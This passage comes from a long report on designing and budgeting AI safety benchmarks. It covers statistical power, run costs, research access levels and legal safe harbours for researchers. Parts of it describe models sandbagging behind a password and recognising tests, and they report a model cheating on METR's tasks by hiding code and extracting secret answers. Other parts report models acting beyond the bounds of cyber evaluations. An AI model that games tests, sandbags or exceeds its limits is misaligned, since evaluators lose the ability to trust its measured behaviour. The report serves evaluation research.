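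Correlation within task families further increases the number of tasks needed. If the differences between models were as closely correlated within families as the violations are, the requirement would rise from 550 tasks to about 2,000, and the 300 tasks, run once each, could reliably detect only a gap of about 14 points. The true numbers may be lower, since a family that raises both models' violation rates equally adds nothing to the difference between them.

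Comparing ten models means comparing 45 pairs. Even if all ten were equally safe, testing each pair at a 5% error rate would produce about two false differences on average. Holm's correction guards against this by testing the clearest difference at a threshold of 0.05/45, which requires about twice as many tasks for the same power. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, performs this correction and calculates clustered standard errors and power. On the two leaderboards examined in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), many gaps between neighbouring models were too small for the benchmark to detect.

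More tasks also can't remove uncertainty that comes from the harness. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied how well agent benchmarks rank models, using the reliability formula:

reliability = M / (M + T/n + H/h + E/(n × h))

M is the variance between models. T and H measure how much the models' relative performance changes from one task to another and from one harness to another, h is the number of harnesses, and E is the remaining noise. Increasing the number of tasks, n, does not change H/h. Depending on the benchmark, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking fixed combinations of model and harness, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the models themselves. Unlimited extra tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. A team that has used only one harness should therefore make claims about the combination,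 not the model.

Some of the apparent harness effect may be due to faulty grading. Much of the data came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton University project that runs many models on nine existing benchmarks. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) found that HAL had graded only 51% of one harness's attempts at an airline benchmark and recorded the rest as failures. Grading those attempts closed a 13-point gap with another harness. In OffLimits, an ungraded run would look like a run without a violation, so the score leaves out trials in which the harness failed. The team should also report how many trials were left out.

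### When a model never breaks a restriction

A model with no violations in 300 tasks may still break restrictions occasionally. If its true rate is p, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time is:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The bound for 300 tasks is 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same reasoning to sets of harmful prompts. Ruling out a harmful-answer rate of 1% takes 299 prompts, but ruling out 0.1% takes more than 2,995, and the largest set the paper reviews has 2,100. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 has a 73% chance of giving none on StrongREJECT's 313 prompts.

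The bound for OffLimits is weaker still, because the 300 tasks aren't independent. If they are equivalent to 81 independent tasks, the upper bound is 3.6%. Running each task five times doesn't justify dividing by 1,500, since the repeats don't test new situations. Even a bound of 1% allows up to 50 violations per million real jobs if, as in the earlier example, one job in 200 resembles an OffLimits task.

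Measuring a rare rate takes far more runs than bounding it. To estimate p to within a fraction f of its value, such as 0.5 for ±50%, the team needs roughly:

n = (1.96 / f)² × (1 − p) / p

Estimating a failure rate to within ±50% takes about 1,500 independent runs if the rate is 1%, and 15,000 if it is 0.1%. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) proposes a method that needs fewer runs. It alters the model's output probabilities to make the failure more common, measures the new rate, and extrapolates back to the original one. This requires more control over the model than an ordinary API gives, and the estimate depends on the extrapolation being right.

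### What the runs cost

The price of a run depends on how many tokens the model reads and writes:

cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

Suppose a model costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. A question with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 1.4 cents, so asking 300 questions five times each costs $21. Agents cost much more because the harness usually sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. A 30-step run that averages about 13,000 input tokens per step uses about 400,000 input tokens. If it also produces 20,000 output tokens, the run costs about $2, with $1.60 for input and $0.40 for output.

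The price of 40 cents a run in the earlier examples is reasonable for short coding tasks but too low for longer tasks. At $2 a run, 1,500 runs cost $3,000 per model, and a typical $1,000 award of API credits covers 500 runs. That is enough to run every task once on one model and repeat 200 of them.

Published costs suggest that $2 per run is a sensible estimate. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that HAL's first 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. Those runs used about 115,000 tokens each, far fewer than the 420,000 assumed here, but some of the models cost much more per token.

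However, some of HAL's published costs are wrong. Liu found that its software had counted some model calls twice, exactly doubling the recorded cost in 70 of 134 sets of results. HAL's maintainers confirmed the error but hadn't recalculated the costs by early November 2026. It isn't clear whether the error affects the $40,000 total. If the cost of every run was doubled, the true average would be 92 cents per run.

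Averages also hide large differences between benchmarks. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, used HAL's records to calculate the cost per task, so these figures may include the same double counting:

| Benchmark | What agents do | Median cost per task | Highest cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| USACO | Solve programming contest problems | $0.18 | $0.90 |
| TAU-bench Airline | Serve airline customers | $0.44 | $3.61 |
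| GAIA | Answer questions using the web | $0.85 | $17.14 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduce research papers | $1.47 | $11.33 |
| SWE-bench Verified (50 tasks) | Fix software bugs | $3.26 | $32.00 |

Most of the variation in cost within a benchmark comes from the choice of model and harness. At the September 2025 list prices Kapoor and colleagues used, an OffLimits run would cost $7.50 on Claude Opus 4.1 and about 5 cents on Gemini 2.0 Flash, or $11,250 and $72 for 1,500 runs. Both models are now out of date, so a team should use current list prices in the formula and check whether the provider gives a discount for input it has already processed.

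It also makes sense to set aside some money for runs that turn out to be useless. Kapoor and colleagues had spent a significant amount on one airline harness before they discovered that its worked examples included benchmark tasks, and they had to discard all their results from it.

### What the tasks cost, and the whole budget

Writing the tasks costs far more than running them. If each task takes four hours to write, test and review, and that work costs $100 an hour, 300 tasks cost $120,000. The human baseline and the grader check described earlier add a little more.

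| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the tasks | 300 tasks, 4 hours each, $100 an hour | $120,000 |
| Human baseline | 100 hours at $40 | $4,000 |
| Checking the grader on one model | 450 logs, two readers, 5 minutes each, $40 an hour | $3,000 |
| Running ten models | 1,500 runs each at $2 | $30,000 |
| **Total** | | **$157,000** |

The table leaves out the cost of the engineers who build the harness. Kapoor and colleagues say that, before they built a shared harness, setting up one existing benchmark could take a person a week. OffLimits also needs simulated software for 30 families.

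Published figures for the cost of writing benchmark tasks are rare. Bowyer and colleagues cite an estimate of $2 million for CUAD, a set of 510 legal contracts that law students labelled and experienced attorneys reviewed. At about $3,900 per contract, this is nearly ten times the $400 assumed for an OffLimits task. A long contract probably takes much more work than a mailbox with a restriction, but a benchmark that depends on virologists or lawyers could easily cost several times the total above.

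These prices change the choice between repeats and new tasks. Going from one run per task to five costs an extra $2,400 for one model and, ignoring families, narrows the interval from ±4.5 to ±3.8 points. Writing and running 300 more tasks would narrow it to ±3.2 but cost $120,600. For independent tasks, the number of runs that gives the narrowest interval for a fixed budget is:

K = √((cost of writing a task / cost of running it once on every model) × (within-task variance / between-task variance))

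With one model, this is √((400/2) × 0.6), or about 11 runs. With ten models it is between three and four, because each repeat then costs $20. Five runs is a reasonable compromise for a team that doesn't yet know how many models it will test.

Generating variants of existing tasks mostly produces tasks with a high ρ, even though it looks like a cheap way to get more tasks. Qiu calculated that going from five to ten variants of each of his maths templates would reduce the standard error by only about 2%. A team with money for more tasks should spend it on new families.

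Later models can be cheaper to test if the team only wants to rank them. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had passed, which removed 44–70% of the tasks and largely preserved the ranking. Small subsets were much worse at predicting the actual scores, especially for agents with an unfamiliar harness. A safety team usually needs the violation rate itself, and a benchmark with a 12% violation rate may have few tasks in the 30–70% range. A subset could still help the OffLimits team decide which new models to put through the full $3,000 test.

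## How much access to the model a measurement needs

Through an ordinary API, the OffLimits team can count how often an agent breaks a restriction. A larger budget would pay for more runs, but the team would still need deeper access to find out what the model could do if it stopped refusing, or whether it behaved well because it recognised a test.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

With black-box access, a researcher sends inputs to a model and sees its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals or the ability to fine-tune it. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights, its activations and its gradients, which show how small internal changes would alter the output.

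Bucknall and Trager built on Shevlane's idea of structured access and looked for the minimum access each kind of research requires. In their sample of 66 safety papers, five of the 15 on evaluation relied on an API alone, but none of the 44 on alignment or interpretability (the study of how models work internally) did. Their interviewees agreed that sending prompts and reading answers was enough for many tests of behaviour. One doctoral student added that getting statistically significant results was expensive without free credits.

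*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need much more than the ability to query a model. Its main argument is that queries can reveal failures but can't rule them out, because nobody can try every input. Suppose an auditor with black-box access wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. She can only collect examples. White-box access would let her check whether the model's internals distinguish conservative users from liberal ones. If they don't, she has stronger evidence that it won't pander in this way. The paper also calls for "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to documents, training data and the results of internal tests.

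*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum, partly because repeated queries show how a system would behave in practice. These positions are largely compatible. Black-box access suits OffLimits well because OffLimits measures behaviour, but black-box access is a poor basis for claiming that a model is incapable of something.

Researchers also disagree about the labels. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies access to helpful-only models and raw chains of thought as black-box, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classifies chains of thought as grey-box and helpful-only models as outside-the-box. A team that asks a company for "grey-box access" may therefore be offered different access from what it meant, so it should list the permissions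 it wants.

### What each permission adds and exposes

Researchers can use the public API to measure how a released product behaves, and this exposes nothing that customers couldn't already get. However, they see only the combined effect of the model and the rest of the product. If a request for malware fails, the cause may be the model's training or a filter, a separate program that blocks certain inputs and outputs.

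A capability test in a dangerous field usually needs a helpful-only model, which lacks the trained refusals, with the filters around it switched off. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside assessors get public or production-ready models by default and deeper access when an evaluation requires it. Organisations testing GPT-5 for cybersecurity and biosafety worked both with and without the safeguards. The main danger of lending out a model without safeguards is misuse.

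OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had acted beyond the intended boundaries of cyber evaluations run by two outside partners. Such evaluations sometimes use lowered safeguards, so a team that asks for lowered safeguards also needs a well-sealed test environment.

Unlike the OffLimits log, the raw chain of thought can show whether an agent changed a protected file by accident or decided to break the rule. OpenAI keeps this text private in its ordinary service but gave it to several organisations that tested GPT-5 so that they could look for deception and deliberate underperformance. The text isn't a complete record of why the model acted. Casper and colleagues warn that models' explanations of their own decisions tend to be unfaithful, and their reasoning text may be too.

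Log-probabilities show how likely the model was to produce each possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, a single query can show, for example, that the model would pick the dangerous answer 30% of the time, which the researcher would otherwise need many repeats to estimate. In the earlier example of 300 tasks, removing the variation between runs narrowed the margin of error from ±4.5 to ±3.6 points, and log-probabilities could do this with a single run. They are much less useful for OffLimits, where an agent writes thousands of tokens and can break a restriction in many ways. Companies have reason to be careful with log-probabilities, since outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's size and architecture, as Charnock and colleagues note.

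Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that a model has but doesn't show. Researchers can also use it to test how easily someone could remove the model's safety training. Casper and colleagues say that a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo that training. Many developers sell some fine-tuning, but a safety researcher may need to train on data that the developer would normally reject. The resulting model and the fine-tuning data could help an attacker if they leaked.

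Access to a model's internals allows the most techniques, such as using gradients to search for inputs that defeat the safeguards. It also carries the greatest risk that the weights will be stolen. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analysis on the company's servers without copying the weights, or inviting them to work in a secure room on site.

In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model. That has begun to change with the November agreements, under which Goodfire's researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. But even METR's employee-level access at Anthropic excludes details of model architecture, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026).

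The table gives the least access that could answer each question about a closed model.

| Research question | Least sufficient access |
|---|---|
| How often does a released agent break a stated restriction? | Public API |
| Which of two released models does better in the same harness? | Public API |
| How well do a product's safeguards resist outside attackers? | Public API, with permission if the usage policy forbids the requests |
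| How much protection comes from the filters, and how much from the model? | Filters that the tester can switch on and off |
| What could the model do in a dangerous field if it didn't refuse? | Helpful-only model with the filters off |
| Did the model mention a test, or plan to cheat, in its reasoning? | Raw chain of thought |
| Exactly how likely is each answer to a short question? | Log-probabilities |
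| Does the model have abilities that prompting doesn't bring out? | Fine-tuning |
| Does the model internally register a test that it never mentions? | Activations |

If the question concerns an unreleased model, the team needs the same permissions before release.

### Information and time

Charnock and colleagues distinguish access to the model from information about the model and time to test it, which an evaluator also needs. To show why information matters, Bucknall and Trager describe a researcher who attributed a model's behaviour to its training on human feedback, and learned only after publication that the model had not been trained that way.

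Charnock and colleagues combine the three dimensions into access levels AL1 to AL3, which they match to standards in the EU's code of practice. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Pre-release API, training checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, filters on or off | Fine-tuning on any data, log-probabilities, choice of sampling method, filter responses | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning with custom objectives, full access to filters |
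| **Information** | System prompt, dual-use topics in the training data, safeguards and their performance, brief statements about internal tests | Tool configurations, detailed methods of internal tests | Detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
| **Time** | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
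| **Might suit** | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Releases that depend on the results |

A researcher with ordinary API credits has less access than AL1, which includes a helpful-only model and testing before release. Charnock and colleagues think companies could provide AL2 today. They based the levels on public information, so some companies may already provide more access than the levels reflect.

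Evaluators have often had much less than 20 business days. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had access to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for no more than a week. Charnock and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators can use existing tests to find obvious weaknesses but usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. Two people working 40 hours each could read less than two-thirds of one model's OffLimits transcripts in a week, even if the harness worked perfectly from the start.

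Longer testing also has drawbacks. The developer's staff have to support it, it may delay the release, and the model may change so much during the test that the results apply to a different version from the one customers get.

More of one kind of access only partly makes up for less of another. Log-probabilities can save time by reducing the number of runs needed. But no amount of documentation replaces white-box access when researchers are looking for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

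### Why a low score is ambiguous

A model may fail a capability test because it lacks the ability, because it refused, or because its harness was too poor or its budget too small. It may also have deliberately underperformed, perhaps because it recognised the test. Deeper access helps to separate these explanations, as an invented result from the capability version of OffLimits shows. The researcher locks the forbidden item in each of the 300 tasks, tells the model to get round the lock, and runs each task once.

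| Setup | Success rate | Cost of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Public API, basic harness | 20% | $600 |
| Helpful-only model, filters off | 35% | $600 |
| The same, with a better harness and ten times the tokens | 50% | $6,000 |
| The same, after fine-tuning on correct demonstrations | 60% | $6,000, plus training |

Refusals lowered the score by 15 points, and weak elicitation lowered it by another 15. Fine-tuning added 10 points, but the team can't tell whether the model had been holding back or had learned something new. The remaining failures may be due to a lack of ability or to faults in the tasks. A team with only credits would have reported a score of 20% rather than 60%.

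Elicitation can make a bigger difference than this. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness on the same day. In the Standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and used compaction, which condenses a long conversation so the model can continue.

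The two headline scores also came from different reasoning-effort settings, but this doesn't explain the gap, since the scores were 62.7% and 98.6% with both harnesses at maximum effort. ARC Prize publishes both kinds of result because the Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with features its developer built for it.

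Mixing scores from different harnesses produces misleading comparisons. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW had also published that comparison.

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that retaining GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and turning on compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Any API customer can use these settings, so poor elicitation isn't always caused by limited access. Cost can still be an obstacle, since Astra's 62.7% run cost $26,098, about as much as 26 typical credit awards.

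### Deliberate underperformance

The best evidence on detecting sandbagging comes from a contest described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team trained five models, and a second team had to identify which were sandbagging. Two of the models underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the second team.

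The investigators first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, simple classifiers that check a model's activations for signs of deception. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing a sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three harmless models. The probes worked better than the black-box methods, but the odd habits also triggered them. With another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune, the investigators classified two of the five correctly.

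Fine-tuning was much better at undoing the sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct demonstration from the test in question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so the investigators still couldn't reliably tell which models were sandbagging. This is fairly good news for a capability benchmark, because the team needs to know what the model can do and doesn't need to know why it did worse before. The team does need correct demonstrations of the tested task, since training on other tasks didn't work. In virology, someone with the right expertise would have to write them.

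These results may be too optimistic about fine-tuning. Taylor and colleagues caution that a model trained to underperform without a password may be easier to restore to full performance than one that sandbags for reasons of its own. Both sandbagging models were also versions of Llama 3.3 70B.

### Evaluation awareness

Whether a model recognises a test can matter even more when measuring tendencies, because the model may behave better when it thinks someone is watching. Suppose the OffLimits team gets the raw chains of thought and finds that the model mentioned a possible test in 300 of its 1,500 trials. It broke the restriction in 12 of those (4%) and in 168 of the other 1,200 (14%). The overall score is still 12%, but the model may well break the restriction more often than that in ordinary use. Before drawing that conclusion, the team should compare runs of the same task with and without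 a mention of a test, since the tasks that look most like tests may also be the least tempting.

Evaluators have run into this problem with real models. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its release or cause its developers to remove abilities. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples Apollo found at least moderate signs in its reasoning that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the control condition. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* reports that Apollo couldn't produce meaningful results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because its evaluation awareness was so high.

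Reading the reasoning also misses awareness that the model doesn't put into words. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tested six open-weight models with a probe that compared their activations on real chats and benchmark questions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe scored above 0.7 at the best layer of every model. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the probe predicted only weakly which answers did (correlation below 0.19 for every model).

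A score of 0.7 is modest, and picking the best layer inflates it. The probe may also have partly detected the difference in style between real chats and benchmark questions. Even so, a team shouldn't treat the lack of any mention in the chain of thought as proof that the model noticed nothing. Anthropic accepted a similar limit in its tests of Claude Opus 4.6. It found no explicit sandbagging in the transcripts, but thought such a check could easily miss subtle, unspoken sandbagging (*Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*).

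A team without access to internals can still test how much the obvious clues matter. It could write two versions of each OffLimits task, one with placeholder names and suspiciously tidy folders and one with realistic clutter, and compare the violation rates. This needs only credits, though it can't rule out clues the team hasn't noticed.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

High scores can be ambiguous too, and deeper access doesn't always help. In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. OpenAI gave METR API access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought. It also supplied a setup guide for its Codex harness and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. METR published its findings after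 OpenAI approved the text.

The measurement failed because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in it than in any other public model it had tested in the same type of harness, though METR thinks the prompts and task wording also affect the rate.

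The estimate therefore depended on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | None reported |

METR considered none of these numbers a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to do the task without cheating. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gave a figure far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

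METR still judged that the model's software and research skills were not far beyond those of competing models and that the model couldn't fully automate AI research. METR based this on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. The judgment is reasonable, but the time-horizon test contributed little to it.

METR was also somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggests OpenAI would catch worse problems. If a later model misbehaves less, it may have improved or merely learned to avoid detection. METR says an ordinary pre-release test can't determine which, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

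### OpenAI's advice on elicitation and reporting

In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI recommends choosing the harness to suit the claim. To show what a model can do, evaluators should use the strongest realistic harness, tools and budget. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use one shared harness or a standard set chosen in advance. To test safeguards, they should build the strongest attack that the relevant kind of attacker could mount.

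Evaluators need to consider the token budget as carefully as the harness. In one cyber test by the AI Security Institute, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the limit. OpenAI advises evaluators to report a result like this as a lower bound, and suggests also reporting the expected cost of each success. A model with a low success rate can still be dangerous. If it breaks a lock in 5% of attempts and each attempt costs $2, each success costs an attacker about $40.

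OpenAI wants reports to state the claim, the task content, the exact system tested, the budget and the elicitation methods. Evaluators should also check for cheating, refusals, contamination, broken tasks and sandbagging, and explain how confirmed cases changed the score. For example, when METR removed the successes GPT-5.4 achieved by cheating, the model's estimated time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6.

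OpenAI asks people who test its models to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own product. This is sound advice for capability tests, because a harness that is too weak can make a dangerous model look safe, although a stronger harness also usually makes OpenAI's models look more capable.

The main version of OffLimits tests tendencies, and the playbook doesn't settle how to do that. A harness close to what customers use would give a more relevant violation rate than one chosen because it produces the most violations. Running a second harness would show how much the rate depends on the choice of harness.

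### What ordinary credits can support

API credits are enough for benchmarks of how released models behave, such as whether agents respect restrictions, whether chatbots flatter users, and how often a product gives bad advice. Researchers can also use credits to compare released models, and to test safeguards where the usage policy allows the requests. Credits are enough for capability benchmarks too, if the tasks are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them and the team can afford a good harness. A small team may have to run fewer tasks, but it doesn't need special permission from the developer.

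With credits alone, a benchmark can show that a dangerous capability is present but not that it is absent. A public model that correctly answers 60 of 100 hard questions about pathogens clearly has some of the knowledge, but a low score could mean only that the model refused to answer. If low scores would justify weaker safeguards, the benchmark therefore needs to be run on a helpful-only model with its filters off, and preferably with fine-tuning as well. Credits also aren't enough to test unreleased models, to test filters separately from the model, or to measure awareness that a model doesn't express.

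Researchers who can't get this access can develop their methods on models with public weights, as Taylor and colleagues and Heidari and colleagues did. The results may not carry over to a stronger closed model, but the work would let the team find faults in its harness before it gets a week or less with the model it wants to test.

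## The rules and laws that bind outside researchers and companies

A team can test the safeguards of a released product with an ordinary API account, as long as the company lets the team keep it. For OffLimits, losing the account is a concern mainly with the safeguard version. Suppose that version has 2,000 prompts, made up of 50 forbidden requests, such as for working malware, each worded in 40 ways.

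### How a benchmark can get an account suspended

A researcher who opens an account accepts the company's terms of service, which are a contract. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains that anyone who breaks the usage policy also breaks the terms of service, so the company can close the account or take legal action. Usage policies also forbid many things that the law allows. In 2024 the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of the research that had exposed weaknesses in their models, including work on jailbreaks.

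Free credits don't change this at OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic acts when an organisation's prompts reach certain violation rates, which its programme description doesn't specify. It measures these rates across the whole organisation and recommends that a research group share one account, so it could cut off the whole group over one person's malware prompts. Its penalties in 2024 ranged from warnings and slower service to suspension and deletion, according to *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation.

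A suspension can also distort the result. Suppose the OffLimits team sends its mildest wordings first and loses its account after 1,200 prompts, of which 36 got through, a success rate of 3%. If 12% of the remaining 800 prompts would have got through, the full test would have given 132 successes out of 2,000, or 6.6%. The team should therefore send the prompts in random order, so that a suspension makes the result less precise but not misleadingly low.

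Suspensions of researchers seem to be uncommon. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and, most often, the image company Midjourney, but described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. Their evidence comes from informal discussions among people who had gone ahead with safety research, so it leaves out anyone the rules had deterred. One artist who showed that Midjourney reproduced copyrighted images lost several accounts without warning. Replacing them cost hundreds of dollars and was difficult because Midjourney had also blocked his payment cards and email addresses.

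The threat of suspension can influence research even if companies rarely carry it out. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers may choose milder attacks or wait to see what happens to others. If so, published benchmarks will tend to contain the least information about the requests that companies police most strictly.

### Exemptions and appeals

For a close collaborator to get an exemption, an Anthropic employee has to start an internal approval process. If it succeeds, Anthropic labels the account as exempt. Jailbreak researchers without such a contact can apply to the company's bug bounty programme. The programme suits someone looking for a new way through the safeguards better than a team that wants to count how often 40 known wordings work on each of ten models.

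OpenAI's programme description mentions no exemption from its usage policy. It mentions only an appeal after a warning or suspension, by which time the test may have stopped. OpenAI also asks applicants to read its sharing and publication policy, which in 2024 included the statement that it is "important for the broader world to be able to evaluate our research and ...". Longpre and colleagues emailed OpenAI to ask whether this meant that researchers were exempt from any of the usage policy, and received no reply.

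The OffLimits team should ask each company for written permission before sending the 2,000 prompts, and should describe the topics, the dates and the account it will use. It should ask for an exemption from suspension but for the product's filters to stay on, because it is testing safeguards. With the filters off, the team would be testing a different system from the one customers use.

### What anti-hacking law adds

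American researchers must also consider the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. Some violations are also crimes. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the Act by ruling that people who are entitled to certain information don't violate the Act merely by using their access for an improper purpose. Harrington and Vermeulen think one can argue that sending forbidden prompts through an authorised account breaches only the terms of service, not the Act, but they consider the question unsettled.

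The US Department of Justice has said since 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. This policy doesn't prevent companies from suing, and it may not cover testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice. EU law requires member states to criminalise attacks on information systems but only recommends that they provide legal ways to detect and report security gaps. A researcher whose test makes a model reveal personal data from its training may also face risk under data protection law.

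Researchers are still much more likely to lose an account than to be sued. Longpre and colleagues cite several suspensions, but one of their closest examples of legal action is OpenAI's claim, in a copyright case, that the *New York Times* had hacked its models by testing them. Criminal law matters more where the output itself is illegal. In some places, generating certain images is a crime even for research, and no company can give permission for it.

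### The safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues propose that companies offer researchers two kinds of safe harbour. Under the legal one, a company promises not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. It treats their access as authorised, waives any conflicting terms of service, and does not claim that they unlawfully bypassed its technical protections. If someone else sues a researcher, the company makes it known that the research was in good faith.

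The technical safe harbour protects researchers' accounts. The company makes all reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research and restores any account it wrongly suspended. In return, researchers test only the agreed systems, avoid harming users, report vulnerabilities promptly and usually keep the details confidential for 90 days. If they come across private data, they stop and report it.

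The promise gives researchers little protection if the company alone decides what counts as good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide this in their protections for security research. Longpre and colleagues think the most important condition of a legal safe harbour is that companies give up this discretion. They want researchers' conduct to be judged afterwards against published rules, if necessary in court.

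For accounts, they suggest two forms of independent review. In one, trusted universities and nonprofits approve researchers in advance, give them access through their own API keys, and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan had already played a similar role in giving researchers access to Meta's social media data. But a company could still choose very few partners or exclude its critics.

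In the other, researchers register their plans. Suppose the OffLimits team registers a test of malware requests for March. If the company's monitoring flags the account that month, a reviewer can see that the prompts match the plan, whereas questions about nerve agents in June would not. The company would also check that the team belongs to a recognised institution and has followed the disclosure rules. It could still suspend the account if it had concerns, but it would have to explain why to the institution. The team could appeal, ideally to an impartial reviewer with a deadline of about 30 days.

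More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbour in March 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) quotes the letter's two requests, for a legal safe harbour and for independent reviewers to assess researchers' applications. Independent review would protect researchers who follow the rules from suspension and stop companies from choosing their own evaluators.

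### Would attackers pose as researchers?

The obvious objection is that criminals would claim the same protection. Harrington and Vermeulen write that researchers and malicious actors who try to exploit a model look the same to its developer. Longpre and colleagues accept that telling them apart is the main difficulty with a technical safe harbour.

The legal reply to the concern that criminals could pose as researchers is convincing. The protection depends on what people did, so a criminal who called himself a researcher would lose it as soon as anyone examined his conduct. He could also still be prosecuted, because a company can waive only its own claims.

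Protecting accounts from suspension is harder to defend, because suspensions stop some attacks. If each prompt has a 6.6% chance of getting through, independently of the others, an attacker who can send ten prompts before losing his account has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. With 50 prompts, the chance is 97%. Reviewing his account a month later wouldn't undo a successful attack.

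Longpre and colleagues reply that requiring registration through an institution would probably exclude the vast majority of malicious actors. It would also exclude researchers who have no institution, unless a university or nonprofit agreed to vouch for them. Companies have granted supervised exemptions before. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Cohere supplied special APIs that didn't ban people for inappropriate prompts, and 2,244 people used them to test models on secured laptops.

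The best arrangement probably depends on the danger. Registration and a quick appeal seem sufficient for tests of insults or bad medical advice. For tests involving malware or pathogens, somebody should vet the researchers before they start. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal needs a fuller response to counterarguments and more evidence about its effects on misuse.

### What companies have adopted

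OpenAI responded first to the proposal. After reading a draft in early 2024, it extended its safe harbour from security research to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the exact scope remained unclear. Cohere's policy allowed deliberate attacks on its models, as long as researchers reported any harmful output immediately and used it only to document the test.

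Harrington and Vermeulen compared the practices of six companies in August 2024. The table shows their findings on enforcement, which draw partly on work by Longpre and colleagues.

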